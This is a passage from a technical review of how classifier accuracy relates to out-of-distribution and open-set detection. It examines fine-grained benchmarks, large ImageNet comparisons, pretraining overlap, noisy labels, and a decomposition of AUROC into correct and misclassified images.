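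The Oxford comparison also covers very few specialised methods, and the tie it found between the baseline and ARPL+CS didn't hold for a different network. With a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues found that ARPL+CS averaged 92.3% over four of the standard open-set benchmarks, against 90.3% for ordinary training, with MLS as the score for both. On the three CIFAR benchmarks, the two were within 0.2 points of each other in accuracy, yet ARPL+CS led by 0.6 to 2.9 points of AUROC. These leads are modest, but differences in accuracy can't explain them.

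Outlier exposure gave a bigger advantage on small images. It raised the average AUROC across the six outside datasets from 94.4% to 98.6%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this gain to similarity between the extra training outliers and the test outliers. At larger scale, where suitable outliers were harder to find, the method did worse than ordinary training, which averaged 84.1%. Outlier exposure averaged 80.8% with scene photographs as outliers and 71.1% with a varied collection of web images.

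### Birds, cars and aircraft

The small benchmarks don't make clear what should count as a new class. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthairs. A poodle belongs to a known class if the task is to tell dogs from cats, but to a new one if the task is to name breeds. With only two training classes, we can't tell which task was meant, but after training on a hundred bird species, it is fairly clear that another species is new.

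The Semantic Shift Benchmark combines an ImageNet test with tests built from three datasets, each of which has classes that are all varieties of the same thing, such as species of bird. The bird test has 100 known species and 100 unknown ones, and uses labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species gets a list of how often each attribute appears in its photographs. The similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the attributes appear in the same proportions.

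For example, suppose there were only two attributes, and 90% of the photographs of a known species showed a hooked bill and 10% showed a yellow breast. An unknown species with 80% and 20% would have a similarity of 0.99 to it, and one with 10% and 90% would have a similarity of 0.22. The researchers graded the difficulty of each unknown species by its similarity to the closest known one. They tried a million random choices of the known species and kept the choice that made the unknown species hardest.

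For aircraft, the hard unknowns include different variants from a known family, such as an Airbus A330-300 when the A330-200 is known. The easy ones come from manufacturers absent from the known classes. For cars, difficulty depends on how similar the names are, and the hardest unknowns match a known car in make, model and body type but come from a different year. Vaze and colleagues consider the car grading the least reliable, because cars with similar names don't always look alike.

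For these tests they used a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on photographs of scenes. Fine-grained classifiers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but ImageNet contains some of the classes that were supposed to be unknown. They compared the plain classifier with ARPL+, which is ARPL with the improved training but without the "confusing samples". Adding those samples took so much memory that only two images fitted on a graphics card at a time.

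| Test | Plain with MLS, AUROC (Easy / Hard) | ARPL+, AUROC (Easy / Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 83.5 / 75.5 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.3 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 / 72.8 | 79.3 / 74.0 |

Vaze and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. That is fair for ImageNet, but the plain classifier was 3.7 to 4.8 points better at detection on birds and aircraft. Accuracy alone does not easily explain the bird result, because the two networks labelled almost the same share of known birds correctly (86.2% and 85.9%). The specialised training seems to have made detection worse in this case.

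On ImageNet, ARPL+ was slightly less accurate than the plain classifier (78.2% against 78.8%) but slightly better at detection. That advantage depends on the measure, since the plain classifier scored higher on OSCR.

Wang and colleagues report results for the same fine-grained tests, comparing a plain classifier with the specialised method ARPL+CS. On cars, ARPL+CS led by 94.8% to 94.0% on the easy unknowns and by 83.6% to 82.2% on the hard ones. Averaged over birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet, the plain classifier led by 84.1% to 82.1%. This is not a fully independent replication, because the two papers share authors. Their bird results also agree to a tenth of a point for both methods, which suggests that they used the same trained networks.

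### Thousands of species

A larger test by a separate group is more informative. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, trained ResNet-50s from scratch on 745 species of birds and, separately, 1,501 species of insects. They graded each unknown species by the number of levels, or "hops", up the tree of life to a group it shares with a known species. Unknown species one hop away are in the same genus as a known one, and those seven hops away are plants and fungi.

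Detection was hardest within a genus, where MLS had an AUROC of only 68.0% for birds. MLS was still the best of the three scoring rules tested at every distance up to six hops. The other two were the distance to the nearest training image in feature space and the disagreement between five networks trained from different random starting points. Disagreement did better than MLS only at seven hops.

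The logit rule performed well, but Lang and colleagues also found a way to improve detection without improving accuracy. They trained a network to recognise species while penalising features that reveal the genus, family or order. They reasoned that a network may mistake an unknown warbler for a known one because the two share general warbler features, and that a network relying on features specific to each species should make this mistake less often.

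| Training | Birds: accuracy | Birds: AUROC, same genus | Insects: accuracy | Insects: AUROC, same genus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4 | 68.0 | 82.9 | 75.3 |
| Discouraging group features | 67.6 | 69.9 | 82.7 | 76.6 |
| Encouraging group features | 66.6 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 76.6 |

Discouraging group features raised AUROC by 1.9 points for birds and 1.3 for insects, with almost no change in accuracy. Strengthening the penalty raised AUROC further while accuracy fell, until both declined. Lang and colleagues write that this contradicts what the Oxford group observed. It does contradict the idea that detection can improve only through accuracy, but it is compatible with a strong correlation between the two across ordinary models. The method also made detection worse for more distant unknowns.

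Their explanation is less certain than their result. They also did the opposite and trained a network to predict genus, family and order along with the species. This too improved detection within a genus, by 1.3 points for both birds and insects, although accuracy fell slightly. If encouraging and discouraging the same features both help, some of the benefit may come from what the methods share, such as extra training objectives.

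The simple scores are also hard to beat in other large comparisons, with some exceptions. In the dog-breed test by Bisgin and colleagues, MLS had an AUROC of 96.9%, higher than three more elaborate methods applied to the same ordinary network. The best of the three, Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, reached 92.0%. But OpenMax was better at a very strict threshold. When each method accepted only one unknown image in a thousand, OpenMax accepted and correctly labelled 27.9% of the known images, compared with 14.2% for MLS. A user who can tolerate very few false acceptances might therefore prefer OpenMax.

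In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) compared 38 methods on moths, a group in which new species are a practical concern. They trained classifiers for northeastern North America, western Europe and Central America, each covering 636 to 2,603 known species. To represent undiscovered species, they used moths recorded in or near each region but missing from its training set. They also tested moths from Australia, to represent invasive species, and other insects and arachnids. MSP and methods derived from it remained a strong baseline.

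Chen and colleagues found that training on extra species could help, but that the quality of the extra images was crucial. To keep the test fair, they removed from the extra training data any genus that appeared among the unknown species but not the known ones, because a network could otherwise learn to reject the whole genus.

*CUBE* (2026), a preprint on a specialised method that uses such extra species, reports larger gains on the Central American moths. Compared with training on the known species alone, the full method raised AUROC by 2.9 points for local moths, 4.0 for Australian ones and 2.5 for non-moths, while accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The first step, which added the extra species in a simple form, raised AUROC by 1.4 to 3.2 points but lowered accuracy by 0.2, so its improvement in detection can't have come from better accuracy. However, it required images of thousands of additional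 species, which the usual open-set rules don't allow.

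## Several hundred ImageNet classifiers, with and without extra pretraining

Within each dataset, the Oxford correlations came from small groups of classifiers, only five for the ResNets. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers from two public libraries. All of them sort images into the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Some were first pretrained on a much larger collection of images, which makes their results harder to interpret.

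### A separate set of unknown classes for each classifier

The creators of an earlier test set, ImageNet-O, chose unknown images that a ResNet-50 scored with MSP had trouble rejecting. Unsurprisingly, all the other classifiers in the study did better on it than ResNet-50. The Oxford Easy and Hard splits use distances in WordNet instead, which favour no network but may not match what a particular network finds confusing. Galil and colleagues graded the unknown classes afresh for each classifier:

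1. They started from ImageNet-21K, the full database, and removed the 1,000 known classes. They also removed broader and narrower versions of them (such as "bear", because "brown bear" is known), duplicates, and objects that usually share a photograph with a known one, such as pool tables with pool balls.
2. They ran the classifier on 150 images of each remaining class and averaged its confidence. A high average means that the class is hard to detect.
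3. They sorted the classes by this average and slid a window of 1,000 classes along the list.
4. They picked eleven windows at equal intervals, from the easiest (severity 0) to the hardest (severity 10), and tested the classifier on 50 further images of each class.

For example, a classifier of cats, dogs and horses might average 45% confidence on teapots and 85% on zebras, so zebras would come later in its list. With 11,000 unknown classes, the eleven windows would be separate blocks of 1,000 classes.

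The difficulty of detecting an unknown class varied a lot between classifiers. Most classes appeared at every severity level, depending on the classifier. One exception is the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs "monarch".

The method's drawback is that two classifiers at severity 5 face different unknown classes. Galil and colleagues defend comparisons at severity 10 by arguing that if classifier A scores higher on its own hardest classes than classifier B does on B's, A must also beat B on B's hardest classes, because those can't be harder for A than A's own. This assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence also give the lowest AUROC. That needn't hold exactly, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their average. A mirror-image argument covers severity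 0, but neither argument applies to the levels in between.

The main detector was MSP. The researchers also tried MLS and three others:

- ODIN divides the logits by a constant before softmax and can also adjust the image slightly.
- Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over all the classes.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages 30 predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, and then takes the entropy.

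Most classifiers did worse with MLS than with MSP, unlike the networks in the Oxford experiments. Some vision transformers gained a lot from MLS, including the best classifier in the study, ViT-L/32-384, which improved by 10.6%. These results don't directly contradict the Oxford ones, because the researchers rebuilt the severity levels for each detector and so didn't test MLS and MSP on the same unknown classes. But they are a reason to doubt that MLS is the better default for every network.

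### Accuracy and detection across 525 classifiers

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC averaged 0.65 over the severity levels and ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 at severities 0 to 8. No other property that Galil and colleagues examined predicted detection as well. The number of parameters, for instance, had a correlation of 0.45 with AUROC at severity 5, and within architecture families that correlation ranged from −1.0 to 0.94.

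This supports claim (a), that accuracy predicts detection across ordinary models, with a much larger sample than the Oxford one. But many of the 525 networks are different sizes or versions of the same design, so they are weaker evidence than 525 unrelated networks would be.

At severities 9 and 10, accuracy became less informative about detection, and at severity 10 detection was close to chance. More recent networks also have difficulty detecting unknown classes that are similar enough to the known ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a large vision transformer, EVA02-L-448, reached an AUROC of 96.2% on an existing test set but 84.2% on 655 harder images, even with the best of 21 post-hoc detectors for each set.

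The correlation was also weaker among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, about 105 networks, where it ranged from 0.34 to 0.43. In that group, the best predictor of detection was how well a classifier's confidence separated its correct labels from its errors. Galil and colleagues measured this with a second AUROC, computed on known images only, which is the probability that a correctly labelled image gets a higher confidence than a mislabelled one. This second AUROC's correlation with detection was 0.4 to 0.5 across all the classifiers and 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate fifth.

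### Restriction of range

Correlations usually shrink when the sample covers a narrower range, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Because of this effect, called restriction of range, the fall in the accuracy correlation does not by itself show that accuracy stops mattering once a classifier is good enough.

In an invented example, ten classifiers come in pairs of equal accuracy:

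| Accuracy (%) | First classifier, AUROC (%) | Second classifier, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67 | 73 |
| 65 | 69 | 75 |
| 70 | 71 | 77 |
| 75 | 73 | 79 |
| 80 | 75 | 81 |

The Pearson correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.69 for all ten classifiers but only 0.32 for the four most accurate. Throughout the table, though, each extra point of accuracy goes with 0.4 points of AUROC, and each classifier's AUROC is 3 points above or below the line. The correlation is lower for the top four because their accuracies span a narrower range, so the gap between the two classifiers in a pair accounts for more of the variation in AUROC.

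In general, if AUROC rises by $b$ points per point of accuracy, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the accuracies and $\sigma_e$ is the scatter around the line. Reducing $\sigma_x$ lowers $r$ even when $b$ and $\sigma_e$ stay fixed.

If the 525 accuracies followed a bell curve, their standard deviation within the top fifth would be 0.47 times that of the whole group. Correlations of 0.60 and 0.73 would then fall to about 0.33 and 0.45 within that fifth, nearly the same as the range Galil and colleagues found. So the narrower range of accuracies could explain the whole drop.

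However, the answer depends heavily on how the accuracies are distributed. If they were evenly spread, the standard deviation in the top fifth would be only 0.2 times that of the full set, and a correlation of 0.65 would fall to 0.17. The observed 0.34 to 0.43 would then suggest a stronger link at the top. The formula is also for Pearson correlations, whereas Galil and colleagues used Spearman. We can't tell from the fall in the correlation alone whether the link weakens. We would need to compare the slope and scatter in the top group with those in the rest, and a rank correlation gives neither.

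Restriction of range is a less likely explanation for the rise in the other correlation, because it normally lowers correlations. Large differences in accuracy may hide the effect of well-ordered confidences in the full sample, and the effect may become visible among classifiers of similar accuracy. Both AUROCs also use the same confidence score, which probably contributes. However, when CLIP models, which are trained to match images with text, were scored by the similarity between an image and the class names, they detected unknown classes well but were worse than other models at ranking their own errors. The best CLIP version outperformed 96% of the other classifiers at detection on average.

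### More epochs and more data

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, had already looked for a link between accuracy and detection and concluded that none holds in general. For an experiment in their appendix, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 three times at each of seven training lengths, from 50 to 500 epochs. Accuracy rose with every increase in training, but AUROC with house numbers as the unknowns fell beyond 200 epochs.

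This is evidence against the strong form of claim (b), that any increase in accuracy improves detection. The evidence is limited because it comes from one architecture and one far-OOD test set, and because AUROC varied much more than accuracy between networks with the same training. In the Oxford experiments on TinyImageNet, longer training improved both accuracy and AUROC.

The same paper's main results cover a much wider range of accuracies and look quite different. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on each of three datasets, first with all the training images and then with a tenth of them. They tested the networks on 16 combinations of known and unknown datasets. The AUROCs below are averages of their MSP results.

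| Known classes | Accuracy, 10% of data | Accuracy, all data | AUROC, 10% of data | AUROC, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 95.8 | 73.9 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 62.0 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | 92.0 | 96.1 | 92.6 | 95.5 |

With the full data, AUROC was higher in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was CIFAR-10 with celebrity faces as the unknowns, where it fell from 75.4% to 74.3%. So when accuracy changes by many points, detection usually changes with it. Among networks that are all fairly accurate, random variation and training details can matter more. As in the Oxford experiments, better features could explain the gains in both accuracy and detection.

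More data also changed which detector did best. The Mahalanobis score, which is based on distances between features, beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 combinations with the full data but on only 3 with a tenth of it.

### Pretrained transformers on CIFAR-100

Developers often train a network on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then continue on the smaller dataset they care about (fine-tuning). Early evidence that pretraining helps detection was mixed. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that pretraining raised the average AUROC of MSP on Tiny ImageNet from 71.8% to 73.9% across eight kinds of unknown input. But nearly all of that gain came from one type of random noise. When that noise is excluded, the average is about 75% with or without pretraining.

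*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) found a much larger benefit on a near-OOD test. The researchers fine-tuned vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unknowns. The best earlier AUROC was about 85%. Their best transformer reached 96%, which matched a rough estimate of human performance that they made by doing an easier version of the task themselves.

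Their best results used the Mahalanobis score. For each known class $c$, it measures how far an image's features $f(x)$ are from the average features $\mu_c$ of that class:

$$d_c(x) = (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within a class. Suppose dogs vary by about 10 units in one feature and, independently, by about 1 unit in another. An image 5 units from the average dog is ordinary if the difference is in the first feature, but very unusual if it is in the second. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class and treats distant images as unknown.

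| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller (a ResNet) | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| BiT, larger (a ResNet) | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| Same transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| DINO transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

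The larger BiT network is both more accurate and better at detection than the smaller one, but this pattern does not hold between architectures. The larger BiT is slightly more accurate than the vision transformer, yet its AUROC is 5.4 points lower with Mahalanobis and 8.2 points lower with MSP, although both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

For the last two rows, Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the ordinary transformer early, so that it was about as accurate as DINO. It still detected out-of-distribution inputs better than DINO, by more than 4 points with Mahalanobis and more than 7 points with MSP. They attribute the difference to the labels used in pretraining.

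These gaps may be unreliable. When *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same transformer design, the best run reached 95.2% with Mahalanobis, close to the original 95.5%. But the average over five runs was 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so a gap of 4 or 5 points between two single runs could be due to chance.

### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

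A more basic problem is that ImageNet-21K includes animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. A transformer pretrained on it may therefore have already learned to recognise the cats and trucks that are treated as unknown in the experiment. Fine-tuning replaces the last layer, which removes the "truck" output, but the features that distinguish trucks from other vehicles may remain. If they do, a high AUROC shows that the network can reject classes missing from its current labels, which is easier than rejecting classes that were absent from all its training data.

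(This is separate from the problem in *In or Out?* (2023), where known classes turn up among the supposedly unknown test images.)

Other experiments by Fort and colleagues show how much such knowledge can help. Giving a fine-tuned transformer a single labelled image of each CIFAR-10 class raised its AUROC to 98.7%. CLIP, without any fine-tuning, had an AUROC of 69.5% when given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, and 94.7% when also given the names of the unknown classes.

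The same overlap affects the ImageNet studies. Vaze and colleagues concede it for their vision transformer, and their MLP-Mixer had the same kind of pretraining. Galil and colleagues don't discuss the overlap, although they drew all their unknown classes from ImageNet-21K and some of their classifiers had trained on it. If pretraining raises accuracy and exposes a network to the unknown classes, it could produce part of the correlation between accuracy and AUROC.

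The size of this effect is unclear. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether they had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and found that pretraining improved detection. At severities 0 to 3, it helped more than distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, but distillation helped more at most of the higher severities. Exposure doesn't guarantee good detection, since some vision transformers did much worse than others that had trained on a similar amount of data.

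*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) compares transformers by their pretraining data, using unknown images that people had individually checked for known classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were the best detectors. With Mahalanobis-based scores, networks that started from CLIP did significantly worse at similar accuracy. CLIP is trained on 400 million captioned images, which presumably include most everyday objects too. Exposure to those objects alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage of ImageNet-21K, though training on its detailed labels could still explain much of it. DINO's weaker results on CIFAR-100 support the same conclusion.

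The best evidence that pretraining helps without this overlap comes from a study of bacterial DNA. Fort and colleagues trained a transformer to classify short sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and used classes discovered after 2016 as the unknowns. They pretrained it to fill in hidden letters in unlabelled sequences, none of them from the unknown test classes. Its accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 85.9% for an earlier convolutional network, and its AUROC with the Mahalanobis score was 77.5%, compared with 64.8%. But the architecture also changed, and the pretraining data included other bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the transformer had already been trained on some sequences from outside the known classes.

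A cleaner test would be to pretrain two identical networks, one on the full database and one with the unknown classes removed, then fine-tune both the same way.

### Different detectors for different networks

Fort's transformers did better with Mahalanobis than with MSP, and the best transformer in Galil's study did best with MLS. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern in such differences in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). They compared 22 detectors on two main architectures, a convolutional VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They trained the VGG-13 in three ways, which differ in the loss and how the network learns to estimate confidence.

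On the convolutional networks, scores based on logits did best for unknowns that resembled the known classes, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the unknowns became less similar to those classes. On the transformers, the best detectors mostly measured how badly an image's features fit the directions in which known images vary. We can't tell whether the architecture or the pretraining explains the difference, because the transformers also had extra pretraining.

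Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the pattern to neural collapse. Late in training, the features of images in the same class, such as dogs, tend to shrink towards a single point, the points for different classes spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights line up with them. The VGG-13 networks were much closer to this state than the transformers were. Networks with similar degrees of collapse also tended to have similar detector rankings. The correlations were 0.37 to 0.70, and 0.32 to 0.59 after controlling for performance on the known classes.

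So two classifiers with the same accuracy may need different detectors. Because Galil's study used MSP throughout, some of the scatter in its correlation may come from networks whose features would suit another score.

The researchers also used measurements of collapse to choose detectors for a new network without using any unknown images. Trained on the VGG-13 results, their method picked a shortlist for each ResNet-18. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest fixed choice and the best of all 22 detectors. But on other kinds of network, including fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet classifiers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

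## Noisy training labels and the role of misclassified images

The classifiers in the earlier sections mostly learned from carefully checked labels. Labels in real datasets are often wrong, and a classifier that learns from them is usually less accurate. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 post-hoc detectors on classifiers trained with wrong labels. They found that most detectors have trouble telling unknown images from known ones that the classifier has misclassified. They proposed that this explains part of the correlation between accuracy and detection, because a classifier that makes fewer errors gives the detector fewer known images to confuse with unknown ones.

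### Training on wrong labels

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Clothing1M, a set of product photographs from shopping websites in 14 categories. Each has a correct set of labels and at least one set with real mistakes. For CIFAR-10, three crowd workers labelled each photograph. Taking the majority vote gives 9% wrong labels, one answer at random gives 17%, and the worst answer gives 40%. For CIFAR-100, 40% of the crowd's labels are wrong, or 26% if its 100 classes are merged into 20. Clothing1M's noisy labels were taken automatically from text on the websites, and 38% are wrong.

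Each real set of mistakes has two artificial counterparts with the same share of wrong labels. One keeps the real pattern of confusion between classes but applies it to randomly chosen photographs. For example, if the crowd labelled 200 cats as "dog", 200 random cats get the label "dog". In the other, called uniform noise, every wrong class is equally likely.

With the four clean versions, this made 22 sets of training labels. The researchers trained three architectures (ResNet-18, MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer) on each set, using three random starting points for each architecture. They saved each network twice, once when its validation accuracy peaked and once at the end of training, which gave 396 classifiers. The test labels were always correct. The unknown images came from seven sources, including handwritten digits, satellite photographs and food. The results below are medians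 over the seven sources.

When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5%. The table shows the best AUROC (%) that four of the detectors reached with any of the 18 classifiers trained on each set of real labels.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | 38% wrong |
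|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| MLS | 91.3 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 83.3 | 72.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the closest training images. GRAM measures which features tend to be active together at every layer of the network, and checks whether the values are in the range found among training images of each class. Both held up better than MSP in most columns. But the table reports only the best classifier, which favours GRAM because it worked well with the ResNet-18 and was often worse than guessing with the other two architectures.

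Accuracy correlated with AUROC most strongly for MSP, and generally less strongly for detectors that use earlier layers. These correlations pool different datasets and architectures, a weakness they share with the Oxford group's correlation of 0.95. Within a dataset, using the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy improved detection for almost all the detectors, which fits the correlation better.

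Accuracy explains detection performance less well when the kind of label noise varies. For a given dataset and share of wrong labels, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no significant difference in classifier accuracy between real and artificial labeling mistakes, but most detectors did worse with the artificial ones. With 17% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the best AUROC for MLS was 88.8% with real mistakes and 78.0% with uniform artificial noise.

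A likely reason is that uniform label noise makes the classifier less confident about every image. If 17% of all labels are wrong at random, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier assigns the correct class a probability of about 83%, even for clear photographs. Real labeling mistakes are concentrated on ambiguous photographs, so the classifier can stay close to 100% confident on the clear ones, which makes their scores easier to distinguish from those of unknown images. Two classifiers can therefore be equally accurate and still differ a lot in how well their scores separate known from unknown images.

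*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels improve classification but are largely ineffective when applied directly to OOD detection. This is evidence against the strong form of claim (b), that any increase in accuracy improves detection.

### Scoring the errors separately

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues split the known test images into those the classifier had labelled correctly and those it had misclassified, to find out where detection was failing. They calculated an AUROC for each group against the same unknown images.

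For MSP, the median AUROC on misclassified images was about 50%, no better than guessing. This would happen if, for example, the classifier gave a blurry dog 55% for "cat" and a teapot 55% for "dog", since both images would get the same MSP score. The only detectors with a median of at least 60% were GRAM, two of the three based on Mahalanobis distance, and VIM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features are from the main directions of the training data. The other 16 had medians of 55% or less.

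For all 20 detectors, the correlation between classifier accuracy and AUROC on misclassified images was absent or weak (below 0.2). This includes MSP, which had the strongest correlation when all known images were counted.

Each classifier is tested on its own errors. An accurate classifier gets the easy images right, so its errors are probably on the dim, cluttered or ambiguous ones. Its AUROC on those images could stay at 50% even if it would beat a weaker classifier on any fixed set of images. The weak correlation therefore doesn't rule out that better classifiers handle difficult images better.

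The supplement to *A noisy elephant in the room* also covers failure detection, the task of separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones. Of the 20 detectors, 16 had higher AUROCs on this task than on out-of-distribution detection, which they were designed for. GRAM and two Mahalanobis detectors did better at out-of-distribution detection, and the comparison was inconclusive for VIM.

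### AUROC as a weighted average

AUROC compares a random known image with a random unknown one. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the known image is a correctly labelled one with probability $a$ and a misclassified one with probability $1-a$. So

$$\text{AUROC} = a \times A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \times A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC for correctly labelled images against unknown ones and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC for misclassified images against unknown ones. The formula is exact for any detector, as long as accuracy and AUROC come from the same test images.

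In the example from the first section, the known images scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and the unknown ones 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. Suppose the known image that scored 0.60 is a horse that the classifier labelled "cat", and the other two labels are right. The two correctly classified images score higher than the unknown image in five of their six comparisons, and the horse does in two of its three. Accuracy is 2/3, so the AUROC is 2/3 × 5/6 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 7/9, the same as before.

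Classifying the horse correctly improves AUROC only if the horse's score also rises. If a better classifier labels it "horse" but still gives it a score of 0.60, accuracy rises to 100% and AUROC stays at 7/9. If the score rises to 0.90, the horse scores above all three unknown images and AUROC rises to 8/9. This is plausible with MSP, since a classifier is usually more confident about images it classifies correctly.

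*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured both parts of the formula for 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. The table keeps both parts fixed at the paper's averages and shows what happens when accuracy rises from 76.19% (the standard ResNet-50) to 80%.

| Detector | Correct against unknown | Misclassified against unknown | AUROC at 76.19% accuracy | AUROC at 80% accuracy |
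|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The first two columns are averages over the 56 networks and four kinds of unknown images, so the table is an illustration and doesn't describe any one network. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the calculated 87.9% agrees with the overall average of 87.93% that Krumpl and colleagues measured.

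Each extra point of accuracy raises AUROC by the difference between the two parts divided by 100, which is 0.23 points for MSP, 0.05 for the nearest-neighbour detector and almost nothing for GRAM. The gain is larger for scores that depend more on the classifier being right. At separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones, MSP had an average AUROC of 84.75%, the nearest-neighbour detector 63.15% and GRAM 50.03%.

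### How much of the correlation this explains

If the two parts were the same for every classifier, accuracy and AUROC would lie on a straight line. The correlation would be 1 for both MSP and the nearest-neighbour detector, even though four points of accuracy would raise the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC by only 0.2. So having fewer errors to confuse with unknowns could, in principle, produce a very high correlation by itself. To find out how much it contributes, we need to compare the size of this effect with the measured changes in AUROC.

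Tajwar and colleagues compared networks trained on a tenth of the data and on all of it, so we can roughly estimate how much of MSP's improvement came from accuracy alone. On CIFAR-10, the extra data raised accuracy from 82.2% to 95.8% and AUROC from 73.9% to 87.8%. They didn't report separate AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified images, but we can assume 50% for the misclassified ones, the median result of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. The formula then gives 79.1% for the images that the first network classified correctly. If both AUROCs stayed fixed, raising accuracy to 95.8% would give an overall AUROC of 77.9%, a gain of 4.0 points compared with the actual gain of 13.9.

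| Known classes | Gain in accuracy | Gain in AUROC | Gain expected from fewer errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.9 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| SVHN | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

On this assumption, the drop in errors explains a bit over a quarter of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds to three quarters on the other two datasets. The estimates are sensitive to the assumed 50%. At 55%, the expected gain on CIFAR-100 falls from 13.4 points to 7.8.

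The effect is much too small to explain some of the other results. Krumpl and colleagues tested a series of networks with adversarial training, which uses images slightly altered to mislead the network. Accuracy fell from 75.9% for the network trained without alterations to 54.6% for the least accurate one, and AUROC averaged over 21 detectors fell from about 89% to 71%. Across their study, AUROC was on average about 10 points lower for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. If AUROC within each group stayed fixed, a loss of 21 points of accuracy would therefore lower overall AUROC by only about 2 points. The other 16 or so points must come from changes in AUROC within the groups.

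Their wider results also show that AUROC on correct images and AUROC on misclassified images both vary between networks. Across the 56 networks, the two had a Spearman correlation of 0.87. Both rose with accuracy up to about the level of the standard ResNet-50 and then declined. In networks trained with mixup or CutMix (which pastes a piece of one image into another), the gap between the two almost disappeared, so having fewer errors could hardly affect overall AUROC.

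This disagrees with the finding that AUROC on misclassified images barely depends on accuracy. Detectors also did much better on those images in the ImageNet study than in the label-noise study. The nearest-neighbour detector averaged 84% in the former, while its median in the latter was at most 55%. One possible reason is that 324 of the 396 classifiers in the label-noise study learned from wrong labels, whereas the ImageNet networks used the standard ones. The datasets, architectures and unknown images also differed, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

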